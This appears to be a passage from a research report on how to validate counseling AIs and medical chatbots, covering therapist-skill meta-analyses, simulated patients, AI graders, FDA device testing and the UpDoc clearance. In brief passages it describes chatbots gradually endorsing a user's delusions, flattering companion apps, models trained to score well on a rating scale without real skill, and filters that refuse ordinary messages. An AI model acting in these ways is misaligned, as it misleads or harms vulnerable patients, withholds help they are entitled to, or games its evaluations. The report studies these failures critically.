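Psychologists have long tested whether more skilled human therapists help their patients more, because much of therapist training assumes they do. They usually have trained raters score recordings of therapy sessions, then check whether patients of the higher-scoring therapists improved more. They distinguish adherence (whether the therapist used the prescribed techniques) from competence (how skillfully the therapist used them).

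Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined 36 such studies and found average correlations with patients' outcomes of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. Results varied a good deal between studies. The link with competence was stronger in studies of depression and in studies that did not control for the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the work.

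Later meta-analyses have been somewhat more favorable. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*. They also describe a 2014 analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, which covered only CBT. The last column of the table multiplies each correlation by 5.5, a typical standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores, to give the expected difference in PHQ-9 scores between patients of two therapists whose competence ratings are one standard deviation apart.

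| Analysis | Correlation of competence with outcome | Expected PHQ-9 difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and colleagues, several therapies | 0.07 | 0.4 points |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, CBT for various problems | 0.24 | 1.3 points |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, CBT for depression | 0.38 | 2.1 points |
| Power and colleagues, conventional studies | 0.17 | 0.9 points |
| Power and colleagues, studies that modeled differences between therapists | 0.03 | 0.2 points |

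The last two rows differ in how the original investigators analyzed their data. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons such as warmth, and in conventional studies this can look like an effect of technical skill. The link with competence nearly disappeared in studies that took such differences into account. But those studies had only 517 patients in total, and their confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.21, includes the 0.17 found in the conventional studies, so the lower figure could be due to chance.

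Power and colleagues also examined treatment integrity, which combines adherence and competence with keeping the treatment distinct from other therapies. Integrity correlated with outcome at 0.23 after adjusting for differences between therapists, but this estimate came from three studies, and researchers define integrity inconsistently. For children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found that outcome had a small association with adherence and no significant association with competence.

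The results are more encouraging for CBT, which many counseling AIs imitate, than for therapy as a whole. Even so, the highest correlation in the table accounts for only about 14% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Power and colleagues excluded treatment over the internet or by telephone, so their figures come entirely from in-person therapy.

They also excluded ratings based on role-plays, which are the closest human equivalent of FDA's standardized patients. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, tested role-play ratings at two clinics in Stockholm. Twenty-nine therapists each treated an actor playing a patient, and 76% reached the threshold for competence. The therapists' real patients improved substantially, by 0.80 to 1.36 standard deviations depending on the measure, but a therapist's role-play score did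 not predict how much that therapist's patients improved. However, only 23 of the therapists had patients in the study. A sample that small gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.55 or higher, well above anything the meta-analyses suggest.

### Reasons the link may be stronger than it looks

Defenders of skill ratings can reply that most of these studies compared therapists who were too much alike. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, and some drop those who perform badly. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, which did find the link, competence averaged 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6 with a standard deviation of only about 0.5. Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would be in a more varied group:

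r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation in the restricted group and u is how many times larger the standard deviation is in the wider one. If therapists in ordinary practice varied twice as much as those in the studies, a correlation of 0.07 would become 0.14, and 0.17 would become 0.33. Power and colleagues think the true link in routine care may be stronger for this reason.

Rating errors also weaken the observed correlation, which is roughly the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure). Raters can agree well about a recording, as in the social anxiety study, where their agreement was 0.84 (1 is perfect). If the outcome measure's reliability were 0.85, the observed correlation would still be about 85% of the true one, so disagreement between raters cannot have weakened it much.

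The bigger problem is that one recording may not represent a whole course of therapy. The studies Power and colleagues reviewed rated about a third of the sessions on average. If a rating had a reliability of only 0.4 as a measure of the therapist's usual skill, the observed correlation would be 58% of the true one, and Webb and colleagues' 0.07 would correspond to 0.12. Correcting for restricted range as well would raise it to about 0.23. Even under these generous assumptions, competence would account for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. A Norwegian study, *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, found no link between competence and outcome and gives the uncertain reliability of its rating scale as one possible reason.

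Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko also object, in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, that a simple correlation can miss an essential ingredient because therapists and patients continually adjust to each other. For example, a therapist might give a patient with severe panic disorder six sessions of practice in facing the sensations she fears, and give a patient with a milder case two. If both recover, the number of practice sessions has no correlation with recovery, even if neither patient would have recovered without them.

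This objection applies more to counts of techniques than to ratings of how well the therapist chose them. Patients also affect those ratings. A hostile patient can make a skilled therapist look clumsy, which weakens the correlation. A patient who is already recovering does the homework and has insights in the session, which makes the therapist look good and strengthens the correlation. Role-plays remove both influences because every therapist meets the same actor, but unfortunately the Stockholm study, which used them, was very small.

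Competence may matter mainly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, although patients of the most competent tenth of therapists did best and those of the least competent tenth did worst. If that pattern is general, a skill test could keep out the worst performers, which is much of what a licensing board tries to do, but it would be less useful for ranking everyone between the extremes.

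Restricted range should be less of a problem for software, because chatbots on sale probably differ far more than licensed therapists do. The CTRS might well separate a companion app that flatters its users from a competent therapy program. However, a company can train its product directly on the scale. A model rewarded for setting agendas and assigning homework can score higher without learning to do the other things a good therapist does, such as remembering what upset a patient last month, and those things may be what helps patients.

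Applied here, Prentice's fourth condition requires that patients whose counselors get the same score benefit equally, whether the counselor is a person or a program. Studies of human therapists alone cannot test this, even when researchers combine many of them.

### When people use a model that passed its tests

A large experiment on medical advice shows how far results can drop between a test and a real conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Doctors had prepared ten, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or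 Command R+, or to use their normal methods at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

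| | Model given the full scenario names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions in the participant's answer, 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55 to 0.67 |

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. When a model suggested the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark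 room.

The ranking of the three models also changed from column to column. Command R+ scored lowest working alone, highest on mentioning a relevant condition in conversation, and lowest again on participants' final answers. The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error, but a buyer who chose a model by its solo score would have had little reason to expect its users to do better.

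Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common substitutes for human testing would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

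The simulated patients were also far more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, human scores were only 2 to 3 points higher for the course of action, and the same or slightly lower for naming conditions.

The participants in this study were not ill, and choosing between a doctor's appointment and an ambulance is a different task from therapy. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so the success rates should not be read as describing current AI, which may be much better at asking for the missing symptom. The researchers added the tests without humans after registering their plan, so those comparisons are exploratory. Even so, neither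 examinations nor simulated patients predicted results with people in this study, so anyone who wants to rely on them now has to show that they are predictive.

The problem may be worse in therapy, where patients have more reason to hold things back. A written test case for depression might state that the patient has stopped taking her medication and thinks about dying, but a real patient may type only that she is tired, and the software has to find out the rest.

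### Simulated patients and AI graders in counseling

Developers of counseling tests increasingly use language models to play the patient and to mark the session, because human actors and raters are slow and expensive. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, published in 2026, describes a typical system, built to help train human therapists:

1. The researchers write profiles of imaginary patients. They wrote 102 for CBT and 133 for motivational interviewing, a method that helps people resolve mixed feelings about change.
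2. One model plays the patient in a profile while another plays a student therapist.
3. A third model scores the transcript on a form for the therapy in question.
4. A fourth writes feedback for the student.

A company could test its counseling AI by giving it the student's role. To test the scoring, the researchers instructed the student model to behave like a novice, an intermediate or an expert. They also ran the scorer on 133 transcripts already labeled high or low quality, and compared its scores with those of 16 human raters for each therapy. Telling a novice from an expert in this setup is fairly easy, though, because a model told to act like an expert will probably display the signs of expertise that another model checks for.

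Other tests rely more on people. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) starts from transcribed role-plays between licensed therapists and clients, and compares models that answer unaided with models that look up CBT guidelines first. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (2026), Lamm, Herbener and colleagues had clinicians rate text for an internet-based CBT program without knowing its source. Herbener has criticized earlier research for judging short replies or excerpts. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that he and his colleagues had 65 university students go through full CBT sessions with a chatbot. The chatbot managed the basics but had trouble adapting to individuals, a weakness that a test built on short excerpts could easily have missed.

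FDA's discussion paper would allow a language model to grade if it meets the same standard of independence as a human grader. Innolitics, which has urged FDA to accept AI graders since 2024, suggests that people mark 1,000 items to train a grader, which then judges the next 9,000. It has proposed that auditors accept more than 95% of the grader's decisions.

That threshold could be dangerously weak for a counseling AI. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful. A grader that passes every reply agrees with clinicians 98% of the time and misses all 200. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero. A random audit of 1,000 replies would contain only about 20 harmful ones. If the grader missed two of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample with many suspected failures and report separately how often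 the grader catches harmful replies.

Close agreement with clinicians would not show that a grader's scores predict patient benefit. If the scores correlate at 0.9 with clinicians' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.17 with outcomes, the scores should correlate with outcomes at about 0.15, unless they also reflect something useful that clinicians overlook. They might, since software can rate every session while human raters read a sample. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) built scales that a language model applies to automatic transcripts of therapy sessions. Such scales would make it practical to rate whole courses of treatment.

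Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used AI graders on 1,573 real sessions to examine how therapists' empathy and exploration related to how much clients disclosed about themselves and expressed emotion. This comes closer to measuring patient benefit than studies of simulated sessions do, but disclosure is another surrogate, because a patient can tell her therapist a great deal and remain just as depressed.

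None of these studies shows that higher-scoring counseling AIs relieve depression more than lower-scoring ones, let alone that they prevent relapse or miss fewer crises in use. To show that, investigators would have to give several systems to real patients and compare the patients' outcomes.

### Testing the scores against patients' outcomes

Limbic's session trial used four models, each with and without the reasoning layer, which provides most of the systems such a study would need. Investigators could randomly assign about 1,270 adults with mild or moderate depression to these eight systems, about 159 to each, for twelve weeks under clinicians' supervision. Before anyone saw the results, blinded experts would rate a sample of sessions on the CTRS, and each system would also take the simulated-patient tests.

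If half of the patients used the layer, the trial would have 90% power to detect a benefit of 1 PHQ-9 point, assuming a standard deviation of 5.5 and no dropout. If both halves improved equally, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.6 points either side of zero. Investigators could then conclude that a 43% advantage in rated skill benefited patients by less than 0.6 points, and regulators would have little reason to accept CTRS scores as evidence of benefit.

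Even if the layer helped, the cause might be something the CTRS does not measure. The eight systems' scores would also fall into two clusters, low and high, so plotting outcomes against scores would add little to the comparison between the halves. Adding four systems with intermediate scores would make the plot more informative. With twelve systems, the correlation between score and outcome would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. A benchmark meant to replace trials should pass this demanding test. With little extra work, the investigators could run the same analysis for the simulated patients and the AI graders to find out whether either predicts patient outcomes.

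The trial should also include a group of perhaps 300 patients who see human therapists, with the same experts rating the sessions. The line through the twelve software systems predicts how patients would do with a counselor who has the therapists' average score. If the therapists' patients do about that well, a CTRS score means much the same for software as for people, and Limbic's result would count as real evidence of parity. If they do 2 points better than the line predicts, a counseling AI could match the therapists' scores on every transcript while its patients did worse than theirs.

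## Where open-ended dialogue defeats existing validation methods

Device makers already have a method for proving that medical software works. It suits a program like the d-Nav System, which calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes from their glucose readings, current dose and target. A simplified version with 361 possible readings (40 to 400) and 100 possible doses would have 36,100 combinations. A computer can try them all in minutes and compare each answer with the dose the formula requires.

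The method relies on several assumptions about the device and its tests:

- The device has a fixed intended use.
- Testers can define the inputs it will receive.
- Each input has a correct output.
- The same input produces the same output every time.
- The test cases are independent, meaning that they are not near-copies of one another and that the developers did not build the device on them.

None of these assumptions holds for a counseling AI. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, called it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative model. RAPS reported that the agency repeated the concern in its August 2026 discussion paper. Testers can partly make up for each lost assumption, but every way of doing so has drawbacks.

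### How much a clean test result proves

Testers have to sample what patients might say because there are too many possible messages to test them all. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages. If one in a billion billion of them makes sense, a trillion remain, and that counts only the first message in a conversation.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and clinicians find no failure in any of them. By the 3/n rule used earlier for serious events, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

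The limit is much weaker for the conversations that matter most. If 1% of conversations include a veiled reference to suicide, the sample contains only about 30 such conversations. The software could mishandle nearly 10% of these references and still pass every test.

Even these limits assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. If real users talk differently from testers, passing every test puts no limit on the real failure rate. Suppose the company's staff write the tests in plain, standard English, but 2% of patients use slang or hints that the software misreads a tenth of the time. If it never fails otherwise, it will fail in 0.2% of real conversations, twice the supposed maximum, and another 300,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

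Simulated patients make large samples easy to collect, but the conversations may be nearly identical. In the study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, all ten simulated patients usually made the same choice, right or wrong. If a company runs 30 conversations from each of 100 patient profiles, and results within a profile have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect (used earlier for patients who share a therapist) is about 27. The 3,000 conversations then provide roughly as much information as 111 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.7%.

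Test cases can end up in a model's training data. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. If 40% of the cases were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others, it scores 88%. FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products but would give every developer the same test to train for. Secret cases that testers replace regularly are safer, but outsiders cannot check them, and scores from different years are harder to compare.

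The best way to fix the sampling problem is to draw whole conversations at random from supervised use by the kind of patients the product is for. Testers would then add conversations that involve suicide, psychosis or abuse, and report those results separately. To bring the upper bound on the rate of mishandled suicidal hints down to 1%, they need about 300 conversations that contain such a hint. If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes on every transcript, reading 3,000 conversations takes 2,000 clinician hours. Patients must also agree to let strangers read what they wrote, and those who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse.

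### Replies without an answer key

A patient writes, "I didn't do the homework. I don't see the point." One therapist might ask what got in the way, another might make the task smaller, and a third might ask whether everything has started to feel pointless. All three replies are defensible, and the best choice depends on the patient.

Automatic comparison with a model answer does not reliably show whether a reply is correct. FDA's 2024 briefing mentions comparison with a reference text among the known ways to measure generated text. But if the model answer is "I don't think you should stop your medication", the reply "I think you should stop your medication" matches almost every word and gives the opposite advice, while a good reply that is worded differently matches hardly any.

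Clinicians judge replies better than word counts do, but they disagree with one another. In October 2025, OpenAI described a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health conversations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If half of all replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. If software matched one clinician's judgments 75% of the time, the agreement rate alone could not show whether it was as good as a second clinician or was making serious errors in the other 25%.

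Clinicians can more easily agree on what a reply must not do. Before testing, a panel could set bounds for each situation. For example, when a patient mentions suicide, the software must ask about intent and plans within its next two replies. It must not endorse a delusion, advise stopping a prescribed drug, or promise to keep a danger secret. Any reply within the bounds passes, whatever its style. The panel should also grade violations by severity. FDA records that its 2024 advisory committee wanted makers to report the severity of errors as well as their frequency, since a pass rate counts a clumsy sentence the same as a missed suicide threat.

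These bounds set a minimum for safe conduct but do not test whether therapy helps. A program that answers nearly everything with "That sounds hard. Tell me more" could stay within them for twelve weeks and leave its patients no better.

### The same words can draw different replies

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually by drawing at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Developers can lower this setting to make repeated runs more alike, but the conversation may become stilted, and rewording a prompt can still change the response. FDA's 2024 briefing says that even a slight change in phrasing can do this. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants described the same brain hemorrhage in slightly different words and got different responses.

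McBain and colleagues measured this kind of behavior in a 2025 experiment on suicide questions. Thirteen clinicians first rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions directly. McBain's team then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 replies in all. None of the chatbots directly answered a question that the clinicians considered very high risk, but at intermediate risk levels, how often they answered directly did not match the clinicians' ratings. Newer models may well do better. The experiment's design is still useful because repeating each question shows how often a chatbot answers it directly, which a single reply cannot show.

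The number of test runs needed to detect a failure grows quickly as failures get rarer. If a message draws a harmful reply 2% of the time, about 200 of every 10,000 patients who send it will get a harmful reply, but a single test run has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Testers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful reply at least once. For 1,000 test messages, they would have 149,000 replies to grade. That is too many for clinicians to read, so the company has to rely on AI graders and check those too.

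Repeated runs do not replace a wider sample. Testers who collect a hundred replies to each of 30 questions learn very little about how the system would answer other questions. A sensible test includes a few runs each of many different conversations and many runs of the most dangerous messages, with each of those messages worded in several ways.

Replies can appropriately vary, because a patient who got an identical response to every bad week would reasonably feel ignored. Testers should therefore count how often replies fall outside the limits clinicians set, rather than how often the wording changes.

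### What changes over a long conversation

The tests discussed so far often grade one reply at a time. Suppose 99.9% of replies are acceptable and every patient receives 480 replies, 40 in each of twelve sessions. If the failures were independent, about 38% of patients would get at least one unacceptable reply during treatment.

Failures in a conversation are unlikely to be independent, because each reply depends on everything that came before. If 1,000 patients each receive 480 replies, a failure rate of 0.1% means 480 bad replies in total. These could be spread over several hundred people, most of whom would disregard a single odd sentence, or they could all go to ten people, who would each get 48, a tenth of all the replies in their treatment. Testing replies individually would give the same 99.9% success rate in both cases.

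Laban and colleagues (2025) compared giving a language model all the information for a task at once with revealing it over several messages. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models tended to guess early and then build on the guess, even when later messages should have changed it. The study used tasks such as coding and arithmetic, not therapy, and the models are now old. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest model behaved reliably more than 95% of the time in long, difficult conversations about mental health. This is a large improvement if it holds for patients, but the conversations where the model fails could include many of the sickest patients.

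Early guesses are especially dangerous in therapy because patients often disclose the most important things late. A woman might discuss work stress for five sessions before mentioning that her husband controls her money and threatens her. Software that has already attributed her problems to stress may respond with another breathing exercise. It may also have lost the beginning of the conversation, since products often shorten or summarize old messages to save space. If a patient mentioned an overdose in the first week and the summary omits it, testing only the sixth week's replies will not reveal the omission.

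Agreement with delusions can develop just as gradually. A man complains that his coworkers talk about him, and the software replies with sympathy. Thirty messages later he believes they have put microphones in his apartment, and the software is helping him decide where to look. Each reply follows naturally from the one before, and a clinician who saw only the last exchange might consider it supportive. Loss of insight was the most common problem in the reports of chatbot harm described earlier.

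Testers can check whether recognition declines during long conversations by planting the same disclosure at different points. An actor might mention hoarding pills in the 3rd message of some conversations and the 150th of others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 95% to 85%, testers need about 140 conversations of each kind. If each long conversation takes three hours, the long ones alone require 420 hours of actors' time. Simulated patients would be cheaper, but they may disclose things more neatly than people do, and neither method reproduces six months of someone's life.

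A company can also avoid the problem by shortening conversations, for example by ending each session after 50 minutes and starting the next with a fixed summary that a clinician has checked. But patients would lose some of the continuity and constant availability that make software attractive.

Scripted escalation is another partial solution. A separate program checks every message for signs of danger and, when it finds them, replaces free conversation with fixed questions and a route to a human. The script is the same at message 3 and message 300, so testers can validate it almost as they would a conventional device. However, they can still only test the detector on a sample of conversations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It produces 590 alerts, of which 495 are false. Clinicians who spend 15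 minutes on each alert would need about 148 hours to review them all. The route to a human must also work. In Glasner and colleagues' study of Sona, counselors reached fewer than half of the people its alerts flagged.

### Conversations that leave the intended use

Patients can bring up problems outside the intended use that a maker has defined for its device. Someone using software for depression may mention chest pain, a violent partner, heavy drinking or a pregnancy. The software may then give advice on any of these, although the company tested it only on depression.

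The 2024 briefing gives examples from simpler products. One summarizes conversations between patients and clinicians. If a summary includes a diagnosis that nobody raised, the product is performing a medical function rather than a clerical one. Another checks whether a herb and a drug interact, a low-risk function for which FDA does not currently enforce device rules. A generative version might also recommend a different herb or drug, and FDA might then have to regulate the product.

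In counseling, a conversation can move from general information to treatment advice in only a few messages. A patient asks whether sertraline, a common antidepressant, can disturb sleep, and the software correctly answers that it can. She asks what other people do, and it replies that many take the drug in the morning. Then she asks whether to skip tonight's dose. Any straight answer would direct her treatment, but there is no obvious point at which the software should have stopped.

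FDA's proposed risk grid would take such paths into account, but Covington points out that the discussion paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices. A company whose wellness chatbot drifts into treatment therefore can't tell from the grid whether the chatbot has legally become a device.

Companies usually address this problem by limiting the topics the software may discuss, blocking the rest and referring the patient elsewhere. This makes testing easier because fewer conversations are possible, but it can also make the product unusable. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary messages, about 55% of 40-message sessions will contain at least one mistaken refusal. A patient who finally mentions her drinking and gets a refusal may not bring it up again. Under FDA's benchmark, excessive refusal would rightly count as a failure.

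A better rule would let the software respond briefly to almost anything but direct patients' care only within its tested scope. If a patient reported chest pain, the software could acknowledge it, tell the patient to call emergency services, and pause therapy until the pain had been dealt with. Testers would need cases for each way a conversation is likely to leave that scope, and someone would have to see the patients the software sends elsewhere.

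### A treatment that each patient helps to write

An antidepressant trial tests a known substance at a known dose, but in a trial of a counseling AI, the treatment is whatever each patient and the software happen to discuss, for as long as the patient chooses to continue. One patient may spend an hour a week planning activities she has been avoiding, while another may use the same product at two in the morning to go over an old breakup, and both would count as having received the same treatment.

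A product's average benefit can therefore shrink after release even if the software does not change. A product might improve PHQ-9 scores by 4 points among patients who do its exercises and not at all among those who only chat. If three-quarters of trial participants do the exercises, the average benefit is 3 points, about what a therapist might achieve in the earlier example. If only a quarter of later customers do them, the average falls to 1 point, so a product that matched therapists in the trial would now be 2 points worse than them.

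This worry is realistic because trial participants receive reminders and encouragement that an app store does not provide. The Therabot trial prompted its users to write for four weeks, and Kai's users were students earning course credit.

Investigators can describe the treatment better by recording how long patients talked, what share of sessions included an active technique and how often the conversation left the planned therapy. They can also set minimum content for sessions before the trial. The company could then check whether its customers receive roughly what the trial participants received. But if the company enforces the minimum by steering every session through an agenda, it has tested something closer to a structured lesson than to free conversation.

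### UpDoc: free conversation around a fixed protocol

One conversational medical device, UpDoc, has FDA clearance. It is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and patients can talk to it by voice or text. FDA received the application (K253281) on September 29, 2025 and cleared the device on December 23. UpDoc had to show that it was equivalent to an older device, d-Nav.

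The company's summary, published with the clearance letter from FDA (2025), describes how the parts fit together:

1. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, in conversation or by hand.
3. The software calculates an instruction based solely on the clinician's plan.
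4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Patients can speak freely, but a calculator sets the insulin dose from the numbers the software records. If a patient says her glucose is 115 and the software records 150, the correct answer is known, so testers can count such errors over thousands of recordings. Once they know that the recorded numbers are right, they can test the dose in the conventional way. Under the clearance, the company may later make certain changes without a new application, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires those changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always give the same dose.

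FDA did not ask for a trial of whether patients' diabetes improved. The decision summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable" and relies on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It does not report how often the conversational part records a patient's words incorrectly. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies errors in extracting facts from the conversation as the main risk the language model adds.

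Public statements conflict on whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device at all.

| Date | Source | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | FDA's decision summary | Describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention language models or generative AI |
| June 2026 | UpDoc's press release | Announces clearance of the first medical software that uses patient-facing large language models |
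| August 2026 | Innolitics | Treats K253281 as clearance of a narrow language model function under clinicians' supervision |
| September 2026 | Government spokesperson, in MedTech Dive | FDA has not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device |

UpDoc's claim to be first comes from the company itself (UpDoc, 2026), and *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes it to UpDoc. The alert links the June announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics was less sure in June and thought the announcement might concern a newer clearance that FDA had not yet published. It also found that the public FDA record does not identify any model, version or prompts, although press reports from 2024 said UpDoc used GPT-4 and models from Google.

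The company and the spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive could both be right. In its 2024 briefing, FDA applies the term to devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". The agency may see UpDoc's language model as a way to enter data, like a keyboard, and the dose calculator as the device. UpDoc's 510(k) clearance fits this reading. In the same briefing, FDA said that a generative device would probably raise new safety questions when compared with an older device without generative AI, and such questions normally rule out 510(k) clearance. But FDA has not publicly explained how it classified UpDoc, so this remains an inference.

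A counseling AI could borrow part of the design. Fixed code could give the PHQ-9, choose the topic of each session, ask the standard questions about suicide and alert a clinician, and testers could validate all of that. But most of the treatment would be outside the fixed code. Insulin lowers a diabetes patient's glucose whether or not the software phrased its question well, but in psychotherapy the conversation itself is supposed to help, so validating the protocol around it leaves the active part of the treatment untested.

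UpDoc's lock would also work badly in therapy. Patients on an insulin plan fairly rarely report a symptom the plan doesn't cover, and stopping is sensible when they do. In therapy, patients bring up something unplanned in almost every session, and exploring it is much of the work. Software that locked each time would prevent harm mainly because it would provide so little treatment. The ieso program, in which clinicians wrote most of the replies beforehand, is a more workable compromise, but it gives up much of the free conversation.

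A maker of a counseling AI could not use UpDoc as its point of comparison for 510(k) clearance, because treating depression is a different intended use from calculating insulin doses. UpDoc's clearance is evidence that FDA will accept conversation as the interface to a device whose decisions follow a fixed rule, but it sets no precedent for software whose free conversation is the treatment.

### Human therapists are open-ended too

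Nobody can list everything a patient might say to a human therapist either. Therapists disagree about the right reply, respond differently on a bad day and stray into topics like marriage, money and medication. They can settle on the wrong explanation for a patient's problems in the first session and keep it for months. Yet clinics employ them without testing every possible conversation. Innolitics reports that FDA uses the same comparison to argue for its competency approach.

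No one can test a counseling AI on every possible conversation, but the same is true of human therapists, so the size of the input space is not by itself a reason to keep the software off the market. It is a reason to judge the software as researchers judge human therapy, by what happens to patients. A randomized trial can do this without an answer key or a list of inputs. Patients bring their own late disclosures, odd phrasing and changes of subject, and the outcome reflects all of them. Like trials of human therapy, such a trial will miss rare failures, and its conclusions apply only to patients and patterns of use like those it included.

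The objection is weaker as a defense of light testing, because the mistakes of many therapists partly average out, while a weakness in one widely used system affects all its patients at once. Suppose 1,000 patients use the same obscure phrase to hint at suicide, and each patient's therapist has a 5% chance of missing it. The therapists would miss about 50 hints. If a single AI system treats all 1,000 patients and does not understand the phrase, it may miss nearly every hint.

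That uniformity also has advantages. Testers need to find the weakness only once, and the company may then be able to correct it for every patient in a day. No one can retrain thousands of therapists that fast, or read everything they said in sessions last year. So the pattern of failure justifies more testing of software than of any individual therapist, but it does not show that software is more dangerous overall.

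People also resemble one another more than they resemble a language model. A supervisor who sees a trainee handle 50 patients well can reasonably expect sensible behavior with the next, because the supervisor knows how competent people tend to fail. Testers have much less experience of how language models fail, and what they learn about one model may not apply to another. It is therefore reasonable to test a model on a wider range of conversations than a trainee, though the range could narrow as evidence accumulates.

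A claim of parity should be judged against therapists' actual performance. Investigators could have actors make the same late disclosures in conversations with licensed therapists and with the software, 300 in each group, and have clinicians judge the transcripts without knowing which is which. If each group recognized about 90% of the disclosures, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 5 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a large gap in either direction. If therapists missed one disclosure in ten, it would be unreasonable to require a company to prove that its software misses fewer than one in a thousand before claiming that it does as well.

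## Whether the evidence survives a change to the model

A trial of a counseling AI can take a year or more, and few companies leave their software unchanged for that long. If the model changes halfway through, the trial measures the average effect of two products. Suppose half the patients use a version that performs as well as therapists, and the other half use a replacement that performs 2 PHQ-9 points worse. The AI is then 1 point worse on average, so a large enough trial with a noninferiority margin of 1.5 points would find it noninferior, even though the only version still on sale is 2 points worse than therapists. Investigators can avoid this by locking the version until the last patient finishes. But the company will want to improve its product after the trial, and someone then has to decide whether the old result still applies.

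### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Who makes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning during use | The software, automatically | The model adjusts its internal parameters after each conversation |
| Scheduled retraining | The company | Every three months, the company retrains its crisis detector on newly labeled conversations |
| Edits to instructions or safeguards | The company | A new standing instruction to ask about sleep, or a tighter filter on medication advice |
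| Replacement of the foundation model | The supplier | The AI company whose general-purpose model runs the product releases a new version and retires the old one |

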